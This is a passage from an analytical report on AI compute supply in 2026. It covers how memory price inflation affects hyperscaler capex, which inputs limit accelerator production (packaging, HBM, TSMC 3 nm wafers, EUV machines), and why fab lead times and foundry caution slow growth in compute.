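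TrendForce's forecast that memory will take 68% of cloud providers' capex in 2027 is harder to believe. It expects their total capex to grow 50% that year. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027, that $100 would become $150, with $102 for memory and $48 for everything else. Spending on accelerators (apart from any HBM counted as memory), buildings, networks and power equipment would therefore fall by about 9% even as total capex grew. A Deloitte breakdown in GamesBeat's *RAMageddon* puts whole servers at about 60% of the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, so memory could reach 68% only if price changes drastically altered that breakdown.

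### What the extra spending did buy

Part of the extra money bought more memory, since newer accelerators carry much more HBM than older ones. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. HBM prices were not yet rising sharply, so much of that $20 billion probably went to a larger quantity of memory. More and faster HBM can raise the share of peak performance that a chip achieves, and measuring compute in H100-equivalents misses this gain.

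Purchases of ordinary DRAM also rose because AI agents use CPUs to run programs and tools, and each CPU needs its own memory. TrendForce says AI servers have moved from one CPU for every eight GPUs towards one for every four. This memory is useful but adds no AI arithmetic, so a company can get good value from its memory budget while its compute per capex dollar falls.

The largest buyers may also pay less than the published price increases suggest. SemiAnalysis says that Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than hyperscalers do, which keeps down the cost of its servers. Some long-term contracts signed since the second quarter of 2026 have price ceilings, according to TrendForce. But a shortage limits buyers' bargaining power. The memory maker SK Hynix said its customers were "prioritizing securing volume over pricing", and it reported an operating margin of 72%.

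The research firm Dell'Oro found that buyers also brought forward some spending in early 2026 because they expected higher prices later in the year, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). Buying early raises capex now for equipment that may go into use later, so compute seems slow to arrive even though the buyer has saved money.

TrendForce suggests that cloud companies could also reduce the memory in each system so that they can still buy as many AI chips as planned. If they put less HBM in future accelerators, the shortage could reduce usable compute without reducing the number of H100-equivalents that analysts count.

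### Nvidia's share of the capex dollar

If more of each capex dollar is going to memory, less should be going to other suppliers. Chen reports that Nvidia's share fell from 33.2 to 26.8 cents per dollar of hyperscaler capex, which fits that pattern. Nvidia received $48.7 billion from these companies in the June quarter of 2026, about $11.6 billion less than it would have received at the earlier share.

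Higher memory prices could explain part of the fall in Nvidia's share of spending, but so could the move to in-house chips. Broadcom's quarterly AI chip revenue grew by more than $11 billion over roughly the past year. Some of those chips went to other customers, and the periods don't match exactly, but that growth is close enough to the shortfall in spending on Nvidia that the fall in its share can't be used to measure inflation.

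The share also can't show how many Nvidia chips the companies bought, because it depends on Nvidia's prices. SemiAnalysis forecast in April that prices for the B200, one of the main Blackwell chips, would rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026, largely because of memory costs. A full 20% increase would reduce the performance a dollar buys by 17%. In August, TrendForce said costly memory gave Nvidia a stronger case for raising its prices. Both firms were describing what they expected or thought likely, which doesn't establish what buyers have paid since August.

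### Capex growth at 2025 prices

The four companies plan to increase capex from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If higher component prices account for the same share of all four budgets as of Microsoft's, they add about $95 billion. Without them, 2026 capex would be $630 billion, so real growth would be 54%.

The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates. The rows based on memory's share assume an average price increase across all kinds of memory.

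| Basis for the estimate | Cost of higher prices | 2026 capex at 2025 prices | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $0 | $725 billion | 77% |
| Meta's $10 billion, scaled to all four companies | $54 billion | $671 billion | 64% |
| Microsoft's 13%, applied to all four | $95 billion | $630 billion | 54% |
| RBC's $98 billion | $98 billion | $627 billion | 53% |
| SemiAnalysis's 30% share, prices doubled | $109 billion | $616 billion | 50% |
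| TrendForce's 47% share, prices doubled | $170 billion | $555 billion | 35% |
| TrendForce's 47% share, prices tripled | $227 billion | $498 billion | 21% |

The evidence best supports real growth of 50% to 55%. Microsoft's figure is credible because the company knows what it paid, and RBC reached almost the same total by a different method. The result based on Meta's figure is probably too high, because Meta gave only the increase since its previous forecast. TrendForce's share gives growth of 35% or less, but it is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement. A reasonable range is 35% to 64%. None of these figures adjusts for higher prices of land, construction or power equipment, and doing so would lower real growth further.

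The 54% figure leaves out improvements in chips, which also add to growth in compute. The previous section's lower estimate assumed that chip spending grew as fast as total capex, and put the rise in compute per capex dollar at about 18%. If higher component prices made capex about 15% larger without adding any chips, that rise shrinks to about 3%, and compute sold grew about 1.9-fold instead of 2.2-fold. With TrendForce's share and doubled prices, compute per capex dollar would have fallen by about 10%.

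The estimate of a rise of about a third doesn't need this correction, because it is based on Epoch AI's count of compute sold, not on spending. Memory inflation therefore makes the low end of the range more plausible but doesn't rule out the high end. Higher prices may have nearly cancelled out the improvement in chips in 2026, leaving compute per capex dollar almost unchanged. Compute would then have grown at about the same rate as spending.

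### Higher HBM prices and new supply

Accelerators themselves may become more expensive in 2027, when TrendForce says contract prices for HBM, the memory they use, could rise by 70% to 140%. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that HBM sells for about the same price as ordinary DRAM, although it costs roughly three times as much to make. Memory makers can use their wafers for either, so they have little reason to keep making HBM unless customers pay more for it.

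According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, and HBM cost roughly $32 billion, about 16% of that. A 70% to 140% increase in HBM's cost would add about 11% to 23% to chip prices if the designers passed on only the extra cost. To keep its gross margin on GPUs at about 75%, Nvidia would have to raise its price by four dollars for every extra dollar of cost.

High prices should eventually bring more supply, because they give memory makers the money to expand. TechInsights expects DRAM makers to have about $300 billion in cash left after investment in 2026, around 65% more than in the previous decade combined. SEMI (2026), a trade association for chip equipment makers, expects spending on memory-making equipment to rise 29% to $52 billion in 2026 and another 11% in 2027. But it expects production capacity to grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month in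 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027, since new factories take years to build. Much of the investment goes into fitting more memory on each wafer rather than adding wafers.

When the new supply arrives, prices could fall sharply. SemiAnalysis explains that memory makers keep moving to newer processes even after demand weakens, because they have already paid for the factories and equipment. Output therefore keeps growing in a downturn, which pushes prices down further. Capex growth would then understate the growth in what companies buy. A hyperscaler with a flat budget could buy more memory and still have more money left for accelerators.

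## Which inputs limit the number of AI chips

Advanced packaging limited the number of AI chips that factories could make in late 2024 and early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited it for the rest of 2025. In 2026, TSMC's 3 nm wafers ran short as well. By the end of the decade, the limit could be the supply of ASML's EUV lithography machines.

Every accelerator needs a certain amount of each input, so the scarcest input, which economists call the binding constraint, determines how many a designer can finish. Suppose a designer has enough processor dies for 1.2 million accelerators, enough HBM for 1 million and enough packaging for 800,000. It can finish 800,000, and any extra dies it buys go into storage. If it gets 50% more packaging, it can finish 1 million before it runs out of HBM.

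The input that limits chip production can be a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used about $4 billion worth of packaging in 2024, when buyers worldwide spent about $120 billion on AI chips. Buyers could have spent twice as much that year without getting many more chips.

### Packaging first, then memory

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (3 nm to 5 nm). It concluded that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production that year. A later version of its model puts the shares slightly lower, at about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of logic.

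Packaging and HBM plants have few customers outside AI, so AI designers would use most of the plants' output even if there were capacity to spare. High shares therefore don't prove a shortage. The quarterly figures are better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next quarter. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the designers' share of it fell to around 85%. Meanwhile, their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

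HBM became scarce partly because Nvidia's B300 carries 288 GB of it, compared with 80 GB in the H100. US designers could increase their use of HBM so quickly partly because export controls removed Chinese competitors for the supply. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before the controls took effect. Other buyers could then get the supply that had been going to China, but this was a one-time gain.

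Export controls also wasted some packaging capacity when it was scarcest. In April 2025, the US restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, which left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 of them. Most had been produced in the previous few months.

Factories making logic wafers were busy too, but Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" in those years. AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but had to wait for new capacity before they could get much more packaging or HBM.

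### How reliable these shares are

Epoch AI's model divides the amount of each input that the designers used by the world's supply of it. To estimate use, the model starts from chip sales and assigns each chip's inputs to the time when factories used them, about eight to ten weeks before the sale. It adds chips that the designers made but hadn't sold, and then converts chips into wafers:

> logic wafers used = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

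The formula includes failed packages because a packaging fault usually ruins the die and the HBM attached to it, and so uses up all three inputs.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, the world made about 445,000. Epoch AI estimates packaging capacity by interpolating between analysts' year-end estimates, and HBM supply by dividing a memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's market share.

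Many of these inputs are guesses, so Epoch AI runs the model many times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. One check is how often the designers appear to use more HBM or packaging than the world produced, which is impossible. For 2025 as a whole, this happens in about 5% of runs for HBM and almost never for packaging. Estimates for single quarters are less reliable. The two that Epoch AI calls fragile, the first quarter of 2025 for packaging and the last for HBM, also show the shortages most clearly.

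Outside estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 wafers of packaging in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. They differ more on Google's chips in 2025, with JP Morgan estimating 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI 81,000, though JP Morgan may have included chips that Broadcom made for other customers. Errors of this size could change which quarter appears to have the tightest supply, but they are too small to explain the difference between AI chips' 10% share of logic and their share of about 90% of the other two inputs.

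### Why HBM uses so much memory capacity

In an HBM stack, connections run vertically through each of the eight or more memory dies. These connections, and the very wide link to the processor, take up space that an ordinary memory die would use to store data. One bad die or joint can also spoil the whole stack. As a result, a wafer yields far fewer usable bits as HBM than as ordinary memory.

In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate that HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and they expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at speeds that memory makers struggle to reach with acceptable yields, which reduces usable supply further.

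A wafer yields only a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary memory, which makes it harder to relieve the shortage by taking memory from consumers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices fell 25%, the memory freed would equal nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, counted in bits. But if makers used those wafers for HBM, they would meet only about 27% of that demand, or about 20% if a wafer yields only a quarter as many bits. Consumer sales are expected to fall only 10% to 15%, and memory makers have probably already planned for that.

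Epoch AI expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to last through 2027. According to Epoch, some buyers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and to buy EUV lithography machines for it.

### All the main accelerators move to 3 nm

Logic became a harder limit in 2026 because the main accelerator families all moved to the same process, TSMC's N3. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the older 5 nm process, but Rubin uses N3. Google had already moved with its TPUv7 and AMD with its MI350. Amazon's Trainium3 started N3 production in early 2026. Nvidia also uses N3 for the CPUs and some of the networking chips in its Rubin systems, so each rack needs many N3 wafers beyond those for its accelerators.

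Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures include processors and networking chips, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which covers only accelerators and includes the 5 nm process. The increase still shows how quickly AI went from a minor customer for advanced wafers to the main one.

TSMC had not built enough capacity to meet demand for AI chips. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began, and it has run out of cleanroom space for more machines. SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to run its N3 (3 nm) lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC has since announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, but it won't begin volume production until the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

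Packaging is also still in short supply. SemiAnalysis described the CoWoS shortage as easing in March, partly because designers can use other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor, or Intel's rival technology, EMIB. In September, however, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that all three were still in short supply. Both accounts may be right. TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make, so it plans packaging capacity to match its N3 output, and both can be in short supply at the same time.

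### Taking wafers from phones

AI chip designers can still get more N3 wafers if phone makers take fewer. High memory prices reduce phone sales and therefore orders for phone processors. SemiAnalysis estimates that phones would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If AI chip designers got a quarter of those, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUv7s, provided the designers could also get the HBM and packaging.

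Each TPUv7 provides 2.3 H100-equivalents of compute, so 1.5 million of them would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 22% of all the AI compute sold in 2025. If phone makers gave up all their N3 wafers, the gain would be about 14 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than the total sold in 2025. Compute is growing 2.5-fold a year, so even that gain would be less than one year's growth.

The gain also can't be repeated. When AI's share of N3 rises from 60% to 86%, AI designers get over 40% more wafers even if TSMC adds no capacity. Going from 86% to 100% gives them only 16% more. After that, the supply of N3 wafers for AI can grow only as fast as TSMC's N3 output. Phone makers are moving to the newer 2 nm process, and AI designers may outbid them there too, but that would displace the same customers again.

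Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, goes further and argues that phones and PCs have no more capacity to give up. This seems premature, because phones and ordinary processors still had about 40% of N3 output in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, the firm Patel runs. The firm's figures do suggest that little will be left after 2027.

### How many chips EUV machines could print

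If AI designers can't take many more wafers from other customers, TSMC and the memory makers have to build more factories and fill them with machines. Patel expects ASML's output of EUV machines to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He estimates how many of these machines the industry needs to make enough AI chips each year for a data centre that draws one gigawatt.

A gigawatt of Nvidia Rubin capacity requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers, so the 3 nm wafers alone need about 1.1 million passes. Patel estimates the total for all wafers at about 2 million. Nearly all of the other 0.9 million passes are for memory, at roughly five per wafer.

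A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs about 90% of the time:

> passes per machine per year = 75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half.

He then estimates how many machines will exist in 2030. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 a year by 2030, which brings the total to around 700. Printing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes three and a half machines, so 700 machines could print 200 gigawatts a year if they printed nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

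ASML's 2026 deliveries are consistent with Patel's starting figure. The company sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, a rate of 68 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

The three and a half ASML machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of AI data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. If ASML doubled its prices, the data centre would become only 2% or 3% more expensive. Making more machines is difficult because ASML depends on specialised suppliers such as Zeiss, whose mirrors are so precise that Patel calls the work artisanal. He says that few of these suppliers expect demand on the scale AI companies describe.

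### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one of Patel's assumptions at a time. It uses the unrounded 3.4 machines per gigawatt, so its starting figure is slightly above his 200.

| Assumption | Ceiling in 2030 (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 207 |
| AI gets half of the machines' time | 103 |
| Each gigawatt needs twice as much memory | 145 |
| Machines delivered in 2030 start too late to count | 177 |
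| Machines run 80% of the time | 184 |
| ASML raises output 30% in 2027 and 30% in 2028, then holds it | 234 |
| Machines handle 50% more wafers an hour | 310 |

AI's share of EUV machine time is the most important assumption and, as Patel acknowledges, the least realistic one in his version. Chipmakers will also use the machines to make phone processors, ordinary server chips and non-AI memory. If AI gets half of the machine time, the ceiling is about 100 gigawatts.

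The speed of ASML's lithography machines matters nearly as much as their number. Patel ignores throughput improvements to keep the calculation simple, but ASML plans to double the power of its light source and already sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers. The limit on chip production can therefore rise without any new machines.

Greater use of memory, by contrast, lowers the ceiling, because more memory per gigawatt requires more EUV passes. SemiAnalysis expects Rubin Ultra, the version after Rubin, to carry about four times as much HBM. It will also have twice as many processor dies, so the memory per die would roughly double.

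The number of machines is less uncertain, because so many already exist and ASML changes its output slowly. ASML has expanded its plans since Patel spoke. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. In October 2026, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said even this wouldn't fully meet demand in either year and ASML was looking for ways to increase capacity further in 2028 (*ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, IBTimes Australia, 2026). If the planned increases apply to EUV machines, they raise the ceiling by only 13%.

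A reasonable range for 2030 is therefore about 100 to 200 gigawatts a year. The higher figure requires both faster machines and a large share for AI. These figures could understate the limit on computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Factories using older processes without EUV could also add some chips, at a higher cost.

Other inputs could stop growth well below this ceiling. At Rubin's requirements, 200 gigawatts would take 11 million 3 nm wafers a year, about six times the world's production rate at the end of 2025. It would also take 34 million DRAM wafers, or about 70% of the world's memory capacity in 2026 on SEMI's figures.

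### The case that chips won't limit AI before 2030

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives a more optimistic forecast. It calls chip production constraints significant but "unlikely to prevent further scaling of the largest models" at current rates until 2030, as long as investment continues. It cites an analysis which found that chip production could support a training run with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030. Current growth would require only 10,000 times, so production could fall well short of that estimate and still be enough.

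This concerns the largest training runs, so it doesn't contradict the evidence of shortages. A single company can keep increasing its largest run by buying a bigger share of the world's chips or by using more of its own chips for training. The report cites an estimate that one AI company holds between 10% and 40% of all data-centre AI chips. These methods can't increase total compute, because they only change who has the chips or how they are used. The report also lists chip manufacturing among the areas where evidence about the limits on AI progress is weak.

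Whether ASML's EUV machines limit total compute depends on how much companies spend. If Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta increased their planned $725 billion of spending by 70% a year until 2030, they would spend about $6 trillion that year. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for about 120 gigawatts if all of it went to AI data centres. EUV machines could not supply that much if AI got only half of their time, and some of the money would then probably go on higher prices, as it did with memory in 2026. But if spending follows the forecasts in Vanguard's chart, rising 40% in 2027 and then staying almost flat, it would pay for only about 22 gigawatts a year, which EUV machines could easily supply.

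## Why factories respond more slowly than model releases

TSMC needs three to five years to build a logic fab and bring it to full output, so most of its 2026 spending on new factories won't increase chip output until 2028 or later. By contrast, a new AI model takes the lead about every seven weeks. The factory lag delays the extra compute that should follow a jump in demand, but so far it hasn't made new models less frequent.

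### How often things change and how long they take

The lead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI models, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Hardware changes less often. Chip designers release a new generation of accelerators about once a year, and TSMC introduces a new process node every two to three years. It started 3 nm production in late 2022 and 2 nm in late 2025, and plans to start the next node, A14, in 2028, according to its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

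Release intervals measure the time between launches, while lead time is the wait between deciding to add capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, estimates lead times for data centres and for new machines in existing fabs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said a new node takes five to seven years, including research. Deloitte says memory fabs often take three to five years to build and scale up, and expects the new supply in 2029 or 2030.

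| New capacity | Lead time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of GPUs | About half a year | Epoch AI |
| Data centre for 100,000 or more GPUs | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| Gigawatt data centre | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| More machines in an existing fab | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| New logic fab | 3–5 years | TSMC |
| New memory fab | 3–5 years | Deloitte |
| New process node | 5–7 years | TSMC |

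Construction times vary most for data centres. xAI built its Colossus data centre, which held over 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. The builder of a larger site in Abilene, Texas, aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years.

Factories differ from AI companies mainly in how long a change of plan takes to affect output. A fab that opens this month reflects a decision from several years ago. New fabs can still open often. TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction, according to 张, and if each takes about two and a half years, one opens roughly every seven weeks, about as often as a different company takes the lead in AI. Comparing a lead time with an interval is therefore misleading, and doesn't show that factories are 30 times slower than AI companies.

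### From new demand in 2026 to new chips in 2028

One of those factories shows how long the steps take together. In April 2026, Wei told investors that AI agents were causing another jump in AI use, and so in demand for advanced chips. By October, TSMC had decided to build its extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due to start in the first half of 2028. The table combines TSMC's dates with typical times for the other steps, so the later dates are estimates.

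| Step | Likely date | What more money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers ask for more chips and TSMC decides to build | April to October 2026 | Firm orders can bring the decision forward |
| Builders finish the cleanroom, a dust-free production hall | Late 2027 | Pay for more crews, or for an empty hall before there are orders |
| EUV machines arrive, 12 to 18 months after the order | October 2027 to April 2028 | Reserve machines earlier, or move them from other lines |
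| Engineers install the machines and qualify them with test wafers | First half of 2028 | Little |
| The fab processes wafers and packaging plants assemble the chips | Mid-2028 | Add packaging lines |
| Data-centre staff install the servers, 3 to 6 months after the sale | Late 2028 to early 2029 | Finish the building and power supply early |
| The fab reaches full output | 2029 or early 2030 | Little |

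The first extra servers would therefore start running about two and a half years after the jump in demand. Until then, buyers can compete only for chips from existing factories, which pushes up prices.

If TSMC had ordered its EUV machines only when it announced the fab, some would arrive in spring 2028, leaving almost no time to install and test them before production. TSMC probably reserved them earlier or will use machines intended for another site. It says it plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance, and much of what money can buy is an earlier place in their queue.

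Spending can also increase output from existing factories. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work, shifting orders between nodes, and getting more wafers from each machine. It is also closing two old fabs and using the space to support advanced production. These measures matter because new fabs add little output at first. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC's capital spending for 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027.

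Building faster has saved little time. In April, TSMC planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027. By October, it had finished the building, begun installing machines, and narrowed the target to the third quarter.

### Why a foundry invests cautiously

A foundry pays for a factory years before it sells the wafers, and most of that cost remains if the orders never come. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, which the foundry spreads over five years at $4 billion a year. When the factory is full, it brings in $8 billion a year and costs $2 billion to run, leaving a profit of $2 billion. If orders halve, revenue falls to $4 billion and running costs fall to $1 billion. The yearly charge for the building and machines is still $4 billion, so the foundry loses $1 billion. With these invented numbers, the factory has to be at least two-thirds full to break even.

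Chip designers such as Nvidia own no fabs, so they can order fewer wafers when demand falls, unless they have promised to buy them. AI spending could fall for reasons TSMC doesn't control. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said chipmakers "would feel it quickly" if the biggest buyers slowed down, whether because of funding costs or because AI companies chose to develop new models more slowly.

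Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, as the technology newsletter Stratechery reports in *TSMC Risk*. By July he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. A dip could come just as the fabs TSMC is starting to build now begin production.

Customers' forecasts can't remove this uncertainty, even if every customer is honest. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," Wei told investors. If three chip designers each expect to win half the market, their forecasts add up to 150% of it, and a foundry that built enough capacity for all of them would leave a third of it idle. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand. It has also sent teams to check that data centres in the US are on schedule and have electricity, so that its chips don't sit in storage.

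It is hard to know how large the shortage is. In November 2025, TSMC CEO C.C. Wei said the company's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). In July 2026, an analyst told him that people on the call assumed demand for 3 nm and newer chips was only 30% to 50% above supply. Wei called the gap very big but gave no figure.

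TSMC also chooses to charge less than the shortage would allow. Wei joked that he would like to raise prices four- or fivefold, but said his customers couldn't survive it. TSMC's gross margin was about 66% in the third quarter of 2026, while Wei put one memory company's at 86%. Holding prices down keeps chips cheaper, but it also reduces the reward for risking money on more fabs.

### The argument that TSMC is holding back AI

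Stratechery argues that TSMC's caution is now limiting AI's growth. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the hyperscalers began raising their spending sharply, but TSMC's capex fell in both 2023 and 2024. Because fabs take years to build, low spending in those years means too few chips now. Stratechery considers this caution rational for TSMC, which avoids a loss if demand fades. But it says the risk has shifted to the hyperscalers, which lose revenue if demand holds up and they can't get enough chips.

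The spending figures support part of this argument. TSMC spent about $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024 and $41 billion in 2025. Its 2026 budget is $60 billion to $64 billion, about twice the 2023 figure, while hyperscaler capex has grown about fivefold by Vanguard's figures. Comparing these growth rates exaggerates how far chip capacity lags hyperscaler spending, because a fab keeps producing for years after TSMC pays for it, so capacity could grow every year even if TSMC's capex stayed flat.

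TSMC's low capital spending in 2023 and 2024 explains the shortage of 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 2027 better than it explains the limits on AI chip production in 2024 and 2025. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than logic wafers, limited production in 2024 and 2025, so more 3 nm fabs would not have produced many more accelerators then. TSMC could have added packaging sooner, but packaging, testing and mask making (producing the templates for chip patterns) together take only 10% to 20% of its capital spending. TSMC's old policy of not adding capacity to a node once it had reached its planned size also helps explain the wafer shortage, though TSMC has dropped that policy for 3 nm.

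Deloitte expects the three largest memory makers to increase their combined capex by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027, but doesn't expect that to add much supply in the next year or two. Even if TSMC had responded to AI demand just as strongly in 2026, its customers would still have had to wait.

Stratechery's remedy is more competition, because TSMC would invest more if it feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel. Wei said in April that TSMC bases its capacity plans on customer demand, not on competitors. But in July he said it always considers the competition, and in October he said TSMC didn't want to leave any business to others. TSMC is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Musk plans to build, although Wei insists that TSMC would have to run it. TSMC's investment plans have grown since Stratechery's article, but so has demand, so it is unclear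 how much competition contributed.

Switching foundries would also take about five years, according to Wei, including choosing a new supplier, testing designs on its process, preparing capacity and ramping up production. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Stratechery agrees that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. More competition could therefore help at the end of the decade, but not with the shortage in 2026 and 2027.

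### TSMC's latest plans

In October 2026, TSMC kept its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion and raised its forecast for the year's sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It expects to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than the $101 billion it spent in the previous three years, but it gave no figure for 2027. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion, according to 张. Those figures would be increases of about 21% and 45% from the middle of the 2026 range.

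TSMC has to spend quickly to use this year's budget. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach $60 billion, it must spend over $19 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. Some of the money will also buy less than it used to. TSMC raised its budget in July mainly because of demand, but Wei gave higher tool prices as the second reason.

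### How buyers can take on some of the risk

Buyers who want more factories can make purchase commitments, agreeing to buy a certain quantity over several years. With a prepayment, they also pay some of the money in advance, which the supplier can spend on construction. The offers to finance memory production lines and buy EUV machines for SK Hynix go further, because the customer would pay for part of the factory.

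In the example above, the fab breaks even when it is two-thirds full. If customers had to pay for two-thirds of its capacity for five years, whether or not they used it, the foundry would avoid a loss. A three-year contract would leave it exposed to losses in the last two years. A contract for the same total protects the foundry much less if buyers can cancel, delay orders or renegotiate prices.

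Hyperscalers have committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory, Shilov (2026) reported in August. Google accounts for $811 billion of that and Apple for $57 billion. The total is nearly three times the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026.

These promises don't necessarily reach the companies that build factories. If a hyperscaler commits to buying accelerators from Nvidia, Nvidia can be more confident about its sales, but TSMC benefits only if Nvidia makes a similar commitment for wafers. Many customers will also want to cut their orders at the same time if AI revenue disappoints, and suppliers may then have to choose between enforcing contracts and keeping their customers.

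A commitment usually becomes capex only when the buyer receives the equipment or pays for it. Large commitments therefore make future capex harder to cut. They can also lead a supplier to start building a fab earlier, but they barely shorten the work that remains once construction begins.

### Whether longer lead times will slow compute growth

A fixed lead time doesn't necessarily slow growth. If factories take four years to build and companies correctly predict demand four years ahead, output can grow at the rate they planned. Growth slows if lead times keep getting longer, or if investors wait to see the results of one expansion before paying for the next.

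Epoch AI predicts that investors will probably expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns after each stage, because they don't know how profitable much larger AI systems will be. Each stage also requires slower kinds of construction. A company can rent $30 million worth of GPUs almost immediately, but at around $30 billion it may need suppliers to upgrade a fab, and at $300 billion it may need them to build new fabs. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

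In 2025, OpenAI had an estimated $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that amount around 2035.

The extra year per tenfold increase doesn't produce a five-year delay by itself. At 2.2-fold a year, compute grows tenfold in about 2.9 years. Adding a year makes that 3.9 years:

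> growth per year = 10^(1 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 1.8

Growth would therefore slow from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year, and OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in late 2032. Epoch AI gets a later date because it lets the delays accumulate from one stage to the next, which implies growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Its forecast depends heavily on that choice. Epoch AI also says each tenfold increase might add only four months. With that delay, the simpler calculation above gives 2.0-fold growth a year and a date in 2031.

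Epoch AI considers several objections to its argument but still expects a slowdown, because it doubts that lead times can be shortened enough. Better tests of AI's economic value could let investors judge a system before its release instead of waiting for sales. Companies could apply for permits before they have funding, or pay to build faster, as xAI did with Colossus. Robots and AI systems might eventually speed up construction too.

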